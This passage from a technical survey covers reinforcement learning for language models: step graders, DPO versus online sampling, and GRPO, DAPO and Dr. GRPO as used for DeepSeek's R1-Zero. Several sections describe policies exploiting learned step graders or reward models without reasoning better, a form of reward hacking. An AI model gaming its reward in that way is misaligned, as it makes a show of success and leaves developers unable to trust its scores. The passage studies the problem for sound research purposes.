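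For reinforcement learning, they trained a grader to predict the prover's advantages and used it to train two policies, of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both were more than 7 points more accurate on MATH than the same policies trained with an outcome grader, and matched those policies' accuracy about six times faster. Earlier automatic step graders had added only 1% or 2% in reinforcement learning. The best prover for both policies was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which the policies soon surpassed. It was useful because its advantages distinguished between their steps, and because a good step could receive a bonus even in a solution that failed.

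Setlur and colleagues argued that a policy's own advantages, as used in VinePPO, should help much less than those of a separate prover. They relied on theory and a toy problem in which the advantages were known almost exactly, so their argument leaves out most of what VinePPO improves, which is the quality of the advantage estimates. A separate prover's bonus can also push the policy toward the wrong steps if steps that rate well under the prover rate poorly under the policy.

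### Unclear steps and graders that can be gamed

It is often hard to say where a step ends. Kazemnejad and colleagues split MATH solutions at line breaks and punctuation, then split long pieces again at equals signs. One of their example steps ends with "and furthermore,". A model can easily continue from there, but a human grader has little to judge.

Training against a learned grader raises a more serious objection. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit a step grader's systematic errors without reasoning any better, and calls such graders unsafe as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that they bring back the opaque, gameable reward model that answer keys had replaced. This is the same overoptimisation problem, except that the policy can now exploit the grader at every step.

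Part of the trouble comes from adding up the scores. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.8 and 0.8. The first has a total of 2.8 and the second only 1.6, although the first probably contains a fatal error. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes a method called PURE, which scores a solution by its worst step:

$$\text{maximise}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big].$$

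Now the first solution gets 0.1 and the second 0.8. Wang and colleagues ranked finished solutions the same way, so PURE trains models with a rule people already used to select solutions. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so padding a solution no longer earns more reward. But the rule still depends on the grader, which could give a high score to a response that only restates the question, because it contains no bad step. Training therefore still needs a check that the problem was solved.

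### Step graders in 2026

DeepSeek rejected step graders for its reasoning model R1 and trained it on final results, but research on step graders has continued. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them central to credit assignment and to methods that spend more computation on answering a question. Much recent work tries to improve the labels used to train them. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

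Other methods need no step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to reason about a solution, label its steps and then judge the result. Only the final judgement earns a reward, yet the step labels also improve, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome grader had learned to recognise bad steps. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and addresses the ageing that Wang and colleagues saw by continually updating the grader on the policy's new rollouts. The survey also describes a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct, so a high score from the grader is not enough to earn that reward.

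Even with better labels, it remains unclear whether a high step score means that the step helped. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step graders usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse there than language models asked to criticise each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats a grader's scores as proxies for a step's effect until someone has checked them against actual continuations.

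## Training on fixed preference data, and the return to fresh samples, 2023 to 2025

Training on human preferences with PPO requires a reward model, a critic and a steady supply of new rollouts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs none of these. It trains the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, with a loss much like the one used to train a reward model. Many developers adopted DPO, which raised the question of whether a model needs to train on its own fresh attempts.

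### A policy that doubles as a reward model

DPO starts from the same optimal policy as PPO with a KL penalty, $\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, one has to divide it by its sum over every possible answer, $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward instead:

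$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So every policy is the best policy for some reward, and we can read that reward off from how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. $Z(x)$ is still unknown, but the usual model of human choice depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

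$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l))}\Big), \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

To compute this, the model only has to assign probabilities to two stored answers, which takes much less computing time than writing new ones. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering, which starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate.

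At $\beta = 0.1$, the predicted chance that people prefer $y_w$ reaches 73% when the ratio of its probability to the rejected answer's has grown about 22,000-fold. For answers of 100 tokens, this requires each token's probability to change by only about 5%, up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time, and PPO's above it 57% of the time. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

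### Answers that nobody compared

The loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose both start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%. The loss has fallen, but the model now writes the preferred answer half as often, and the probability both answers lost has gone to answers outside the comparison.

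Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme case with three possible answers. The reference model assigns the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero, and the only comparison in the data favours the first over the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the new policy's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum when $b = 0$. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. PPO cannot produce this policy, because its KL penalty on the third answer would be infinite.

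Real language models give every answer some probability, so the example exaggerates the danger. But PPO applies its penalty to whatever the policy writes, while DPO applies it only to the answers in its data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) generalised this point. According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), the argument is that offline methods need comparisons that cover the possible answers more fully, because otherwise they cannot keep the policy close to the reference model. Training on a fixed set of comparisons can also cause overoptimisation, as PPO does.

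### Three comparisons from 2024

Xu and colleagues also saw the effect of the gap between DPO's data and the model's own answers in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to put safety before helpfulness, using a public set of comparisons. After DPO, the model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the same data. They then had that model write new answers, ranked them with a learned reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. One round of this raised the figure to 86.7%, and a second raised it to 99.7%. PPO reached a similar 99.5%, and its answers were much more helpful.

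On competitive programming, DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning, even with fresh samples. Xu and colleagues measured the share of problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning reached 15.2% and PPO reached 22.4%. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved no problems, and much of its output was meaningless. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples reached 3.2%.

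These experiments changed the loss along with the source of the answers, so they cannot isolate the effect of either. PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it cut the model's score on introductory problems in another programming benchmark from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised the score to 44.4%. Some earlier results in DPO's favour may therefore reflect badly tuned PPO.

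In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of three properties of fine-tuning methods: whether they sample from the current policy, whether they reuse those samples for several updates, and whether they actively lower the probability of bad answers. PPO has all three properties. DPO lowers the probability of bad answers but draws no new samples. Methods that repeatedly imitate the best of the model's own answers draw new samples but don't actively lower the probability of bad ones. The researchers compared methods with different combinations of these properties on small artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and two full-scale preference datasets.

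Training on fresh samples and lowering the probability of bad answers both helped, and combining them helped more. The benefit was largest when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model. When the starting model already wrote good answers often, plain supervised training on fixed data could work well. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the difference is one of speed. If several different answers are good, imitation pushes the model toward all of them, while reinforcement learning and some relatives of DPO can quickly concentrate on a few.

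In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that online methods beat offline ones, then ran controlled experiments to find out why. They found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the difference on its own. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling which of two answers was preferable but worse at writing answers, and online training did the opposite. This fits the form of the DPO loss, which rewards the model for ordering stored pairs correctly and doesn't evaluate the answers the model writes.

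### Refreshing the sampler less often

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the loss fixed and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the answers. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the offline runs, this model wrote all the answers itself before training began. In the semi-online runs, they updated the copy every 5, 10 or 100 training steps.

For mathematics, a program compared each answer with a reference, and DPO trained on a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect answer to the same problem. If the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, that update skipped the problem. For general instructions, a reward model scored several answers to each of 1,000 user requests, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The researchers also ran GRPO, an online method that compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt.

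Math500 is a set of 500 competition problems. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and corrects for length.

| Training | Sampler refreshed | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
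| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates did as well as refreshing after every update. All but one of the Math500 scores have standard errors between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the differences among the refreshed runs are too small to mean much, but offline DPO is clearly behind. These errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem and do not include variation between training runs. Online DPO also did at least as well as GRPO, which suggests that the age of the samples mattered more here than the choice between these two losses.

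The offline and refreshed runs differed in more than the age of their answers. On mathematics, the refreshed DPO runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept the original. This may have contributed to the gap between them, because online runs without the update were more likely to collapse into very short answers with lower rewards. On instructions, every run kept the original reference model, so the reference model cannot explain the gap of more than 25 points. But the 1,500 updates covered the 1,000 requests about 47 times. An offline run can only repeat its old answers on each pass, while an online run writes new ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of older answers from the effect of repeating them.

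The gains were also specific to the reward. Online training on instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both mathematics and instructions kept most of the gain in mathematics, with a Math500 score of 57.3%, and also slightly improved the AlpacaEval score. Answers to instructions grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the researchers chose their checkpoints by a length-adjusted score.

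### Why sampling from oneself should not help

In preference training, a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons usually scores the fresh answers. Sampling more answers adds no human judgements, and the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, confirms that processing the original data cannot add information to it. Swamy and colleagues asked why fitting a reward model and sampling against it should work better than DPO, which uses the same comparisons directly.

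They proved that under idealised conditions there is no gain. Assume that the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy can through its log-probability ratio, that training always finds the exact optimum, and that the best policy is among those the model can represent. Fitting the reward model and running DPO then minimise the same loss over the same set of rewards. They must find the same one, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt:

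$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

Reinforcement learning against this reward leads to the policy

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x),$$

which is where DPO had already arrived. The result holds however many comparisons there are and however well they cover the possible answers.

A second theorem is about SPIN, a method that treats a human demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In a simplified version, the term from the model's own answers averages to zero, for the same reason that a constant baseline does in REINFORCE, so the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

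The puzzle is much smaller when an answer key or a test suite grades the fresh answers, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, because each grade adds new information about an answer the model currently gives.

In imitation learning, a familiar reason to train on a learner's own attempts is that it encounters its mistakes and learns how to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this reason applies to text generation, because a model cannot undo a token once it has written it. Their argument is fair for the summaries in their experiments, which were at most 53 tokens long, but less convincing for long responses, where a model has room to correct itself.

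### Testing the explanations

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for offline and "online" training. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the offline policy and learned from the same comparisons. For "online" training, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post in one batch, and the researchers ran DPO on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points in win rate, with GPT-4o as judge. A round of this training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data.

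They then considered the available explanations. One was that extra samples, even redundant ones, make the optimum easier to find, as extra digits make a Sudoku easier. But nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding more posts hardly improved the result.

Another explanation was that reward models benefit from more varied data than policies can use. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries from the starting model, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from the starting model then did about as well as offline DPO, but a further round on top of offline DPO still helped. They took this as evidence against the explanation. The similar performance from the starting model also suggests that much of the original advantage came from training on the model's own summaries instead of other models'.

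Swamy and colleagues dispute the coverage argument. They point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap between offline and online training, that some offline methods do well without a reference model, and that their own online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation. The last point is weaker than it looks, because DPO regularises only on the answers it trains on. In the online runs, those answers came from the starting policy, so the regularisation applied to answers that policy was likely to produce. Under the coverage argument, this difference should give the online runs an advantage.

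They did confirm that a separate reward model judges summaries better than a policy used as its own reward model. The separate model was more accurate on held-out comparisons and better at picking the best of many new summaries. Both had learned from the same data, so the reason for the difference was still unclear.

### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If training tends to find simple functions from limited data, it can learn a good judge from comparisons too few to teach the whole skill. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple judge, while DPO searches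 all policies.

On this view, DPO still faces the harder problem when it treats the policy as a reward model, because the policy's token probabilities must already reflect where each token leads, as a value function does. A policy can be converted into a reward with one logarithm, but the reverse requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The equivalence theorem still holds, but it assumes that both routes find the same optimum and does not account for how hard each is to learn from limited data.

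A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the idea that judging is simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging were as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways.

In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which required hardly any planning. Online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one point. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Computing this score requires the reference, and anyone who has the reference can copy it out as the summary. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a small one, so further improvement was possible.

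Both predictions were correct, but they also follow from other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers them better, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it could hardly have learned to score summaries of that post well. Optimising against a poor reward model should not help under any of the explanations. The tests show that the online advantage depends on the task, but they do not establish that the difficulty of judging is the cause. This work did not test a further prediction, that the gap should grow on tasks that require longer planning.

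### How fresh the samples had to be

None of these experiments shows that a model must train on samples from its latest version. Swamy and colleagues sampled only once per round and still got better results than from training on other models' summaries. Lanchantin and colleagues had to refresh the sampler to get the best results, but on mathematics a sampler up to 100 updates old was good enough. A longer interval between refreshes also saves time, because many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for the next update.

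The number of updates between refreshes is a poor measure of how fresh the samples are. In the mathematics runs, 100 updates covered about 6,400 problems, less than 3% of the training set. In the instruction runs, 100 updates took the model through all 1,000 requests about three times. The KL penalty in those runs was also only a tenth as strong, and training with that interval was too unstable to report. A policy that moves further between refreshes probably needs them more often, but Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model and did not vary the interval and the size of the policy's changes separately.

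## One verdict per answer: reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

A reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers, often at great length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high school mathematicians in the US, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% (9% in the post's table). o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more computation in training and with more time to think before answering.

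OpenAI did not disclose how it scored o1's attempts, and *o1 a technical primer* could only reconstruct parts of the method from the announcement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training method with similar results in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its two models, R1-Zero and R1, were rewarded on reasoning problems almost entirely for correct final answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the same AIME problems. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential". A plain outcome reward became the usual starting point for open research.

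### A group of answers in place of a critic

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, came from an earlier project, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops PPO's large critic, which is hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token. Instead, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward $\bar r$ is the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} .$$

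The rest resembles PPO. Let $c_{i,t}$ be PPO's objective for token $t$ of answer $i$, which is the smaller of the unclipped and clipped terms, with $\hat A_i$ as the advantage. GRPO subtracts a KL penalty from it at each token, adds up the results over the answer and multiplies the sum by $1/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length. It then averages over the group and over prompts, and training maximises that average. Before the averaging, each token contributes

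$$c_{i,t} - \beta\, k_{i,t}, \qquad k_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1 .$$

Here $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The average of $u$ over tokens sampled from the policy is 1, so the first and last terms of $k_{i,t}$ cancel on average and leave the KL divergence. PPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, so the penalty adds up over the whole answer, which DeepSeek thinks may discourage long answers. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the advantage.

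Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, and dividing by it gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

Every token in an answer gets the same number. If a correct 5,000-token answer includes a 2,000-token false start, the false start also gets +1.73. Sound steps in a wrong answer get −0.58, even if the only error is in the last line. PPO would give the same credit, apart from the division, if $\lambda = 1$ and its critic predicted the group average at every token.

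*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and limited each to 1,024 tokens. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. A learned reward model scored the answers. DeepSeek did not replace it with fixed rules until R1-Zero.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and had no supervised fine-tuning. The prompt template contained instructions to write the reasoning and then the answer, each between markers. To assign the reward for correctness, a program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code on test cases. The model earned a second reward, of equal weight, for using the markers correctly.

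At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty was weak ($\beta = 0.001$), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to its starting point for long. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek removed from its training data text that overlapped with the test questions, but warned that paraphrases could have remained. R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which appeared after R1 was trained, so memorisation cannot explain most of the improvement.

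The answers also grew longer throughout training, reaching thousands of tokens. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek did not directly reward the use of any of these words. They probably became more common because answers in which the model checked its work were right more often, so each update made checking more likely.

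The states that a model trains on matter a great deal here. R1-Zero trained on its own half-finished, partly wrong solutions, and the reward favoured those from which it recovered. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning partly because human solutions often leave out reflection and verification. The results count against Swamy and colleagues' doubt that text generators benefit from practice at recovering from mistakes.

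Longer reasoning also lets a model build on and correct its earlier work. Separate short answers cannot do this for one another, so a majority vote over 64 of them raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

It is less clear how much of this behaviour R1-Zero discovered for itself, because its pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, DeepSeek used the same method to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematical model released before o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. But in DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method evidently needs a capable starting model, though researchers disagree about whether it gives that model new abilities.

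R1-Zero's output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added example chains of thought, more supervised fine-tuning, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned reward models for general requests. These additions greatly improved instruction-following, but R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% versus 88.1%).

### Why DeepSeek used neither step graders nor a critic

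DeepSeek tried step graders early on but gave up on them because steps are hard to define and label reliably at scale, and because a policy learns to exploit any learned grader, which then takes extra resources to retrain. DeepSeek still thought such graders were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it cautioned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable. It used no learned reward models of any kind on reasoning tasks because it feared the policy would exploit them too.

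Its objection to critics was partly the memory and computation they need, and partly a problem specific to long reasoning. A critic must predict the final reward from a partial answer, but a model that revises its work may later contradict what it has written so far. In principle, a partial answer still has a value, which is the expected reward including the chance of a later correction, but the critic has to learn that chance from one result per answer.

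DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, but nearly caught up with $\lambda = 1$. At 0.95, the credit for early tokens in a long answer depends almost entirely on the critic, while at 1 the final reward reaches every token in full. The comparison suggests that relying on an inaccurate critic did more harm than giving up fine-grained credit. It also shows that GRPO needs less memory and tuning than PPO to reach similar accuracy, but not that it is more accurate than well-tuned PPO.

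### How one number can teach thousands of tokens

In the coin-flip model, a 10,000-token response needed about 10,000 rollouts for the signal to be as large as the noise. R1-Zero learned from 512 answers per step, many of them about 10,000 tokens long. It could learn from so few partly because most tokens in a real answer are far from 50/50 choices.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this on more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to AIME problems. They used *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

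$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j},$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin flip. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. In a choice between two tokens, this means a probability of about 99.9% for one of them, and such a choice adds at most about a two-hundredth of the squared noise of a coin flip. Only a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672.

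The uncertain tokens were often words that direct the reasoning, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the near-certain ones completed words, code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain ones forking tokens. They trained Qwen3 models with updates from only the most uncertain 20% of tokens and compared them with models trained on all tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well either way. With 14 billion parameters, the model trained on only the uncertain tokens scored about 5 points higher on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and with 32 billion it scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher. Training on only the other 80% made the models much worse. After 1,360 steps, about 87% of the positions in the most uncertain 20% were still the same as for the untrained model.

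High entropy does not prove that a token matters. A model may be unsure whether to write "thus" or "so", but the answer will usually be the same. The experiment also gave every fork within an answer the same advantage, so it did not separate good forks from bad ones. The results come from one family of models and from exams with 15 problems each, so the exact gains are uncertain. Still, the results support the view that most of the useful learning happens at a minority of tokens.

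Even so, if a fifth of 10,000 tokens are as random as coin flips, the earlier calculation would require about 2,000 rollouts. The near-certainty of most tokens therefore reduces the number of rollouts needed by a factor of five at best. Much of the remaining reduction must come from averaging over training, because many different problems give a similar push to a useful habit, such as checking a result. If the policy changes slowly over 100 steps, these consistent pushes add up to about 100 times the size of a single push, while random pushes add up to only about 10 times.

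This training works only if some answers succeed. R1-Zero started with a 15.6% success rate on AIME. On a problem that a model solves at that rate, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success 93% of the time. Pretraining, which Friedberg's random programs lacked, makes a coarse reward usable.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all $G$ answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. For a problem with success rate $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

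| Success rate on the problem | Groups of 8 without signal | Groups of 16 without signal | Prompts needed per useful group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 1.0 |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 1.8 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 12.9 |

As the model improves, its success rate on more problems approaches 99%, and fewer answers in each batch contribute to the update. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a version of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and samples extra prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the reward part of the update, so the benefit comes from replacing them. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this requires the model to write more answers. Resampling also does not help with problems the model never solves,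 because it skips them.

A second reward can make such groups harmful. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when every answer in a group is wrong, any bonus for length or format alone determines the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because a bonus meant to be minor can then count as much as solving the problem. If all eight answers are wrong and one earns a format bonus of 0.1, its advantage after division is +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get.

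### Dividing by the standard deviation and by length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two biases in GRPO's formula and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both. One comes from the standard deviation, which changes how much each problem influences the update.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantages without division | Average size | Advantages with division | Average size |
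|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 and −0.13 | 0.22 | +2.65 and −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +0.75 and −0.25 | 0.38 | +1.73 and −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +0.50 and −0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 and −1.00 | 1.00 |

A problem with either one or seven correct answers has 44% of the influence of an evenly split one without division, and 66% with it. Division therefore increases the influence of very hard and very easy problems relative to those of medium difficulty.

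Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. Without the division, training follows the gradient of the average success rate, while with it and large groups, training follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ averaged over problems, where $p$ is the success rate on each problem. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, which a developer may well want.

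*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO in a simulation with 6,000 problems and groups of eight attempts. GRPO improved relatively faster than Dr. GRPO on problems with very high or very low success rates, and it raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%. But each simulated problem had its own parameter. In a language model, an update for one problem also affects the others, so the simulation doesn't show which method is better for language models.

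The other bias comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$. If two wrong answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. As *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains, this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO removes the length factor. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same weight.

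*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggested that the bias may have helped make R1-Zero's answers longer. This is hard to confirm, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses one ratio for the whole answer and has no length factor, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*. Some of the length was useful. On 2024 competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens to solve easy ones and more than 18,000 to solve the hardest. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same trends after removing the bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without getting more accurate.

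### Keeping the samples varied

GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, but its updates tend to remove these differences. As successful choices become more probable, entropy falls, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. The answers become more alike, and more groups end up all correct or all wrong.

Clipping contributes to it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, while one with a probability of 1% stops contributing to the gradient above 1.2%. If every batch raised the rare token to its limit, the token would need about 22 batches to reach 50%. DAPO sets the upper limit separately from the lower one, a change known as *clip-higher*. With an upper limit of 1.28, a common choice, the same rise takes about 16 batches. DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, having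 found that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens, though high ones could make training unstable.

DAPO also drops the KL penalty. Its last change concerns answers cut off at the length limit. Grading against an answer key counts these as wrong even if the reasoning was sound, which adds noise to the reward. According to *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DAPO reduces this noise with a penalty that takes length into account.

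### What recent recipes keep

Published recipes from smaller projects in 2026 still use GRPO, but they combine these repairs differently. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and mathematics model trained on two GPUs. Its recipe omits the KL penalty, partly because a reference model would not fit in memory. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, uses clip-higher, and ignores unfinished answers during updates.

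*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) also drops the KL penalty but keeps both of the divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. Its reward is correctness plus 0.1 for the answer's format, so a group of eight wrong answers can produce the misplaced advantage of +2.65 described above. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses clip-higher with a fairly strong KL penalty of 0.1. Its main runs resample groups that give no training signal. A comparison run with right-or-wrong rewards does not, because resampling would have hidden how often such rewards leave the model with nothing to learn from.

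These projects trained fairly small models, and their settings don't show what the largest developers use. The KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the length factor are all still optional. The projects all use the group average as a baseline and assign one advantage to the whole answer.

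## Staying close to the starting model: less forgetting and limited reach, 2025 to 2026

A model that trains on its own attempts can only reinforce answers it already writes. This tends to keep it close to its starting point, which protects abilities unrelated to the new task. The same limit makes it hard for the model to learn a solution it almost never finds.

### The nearest policy that succeeds

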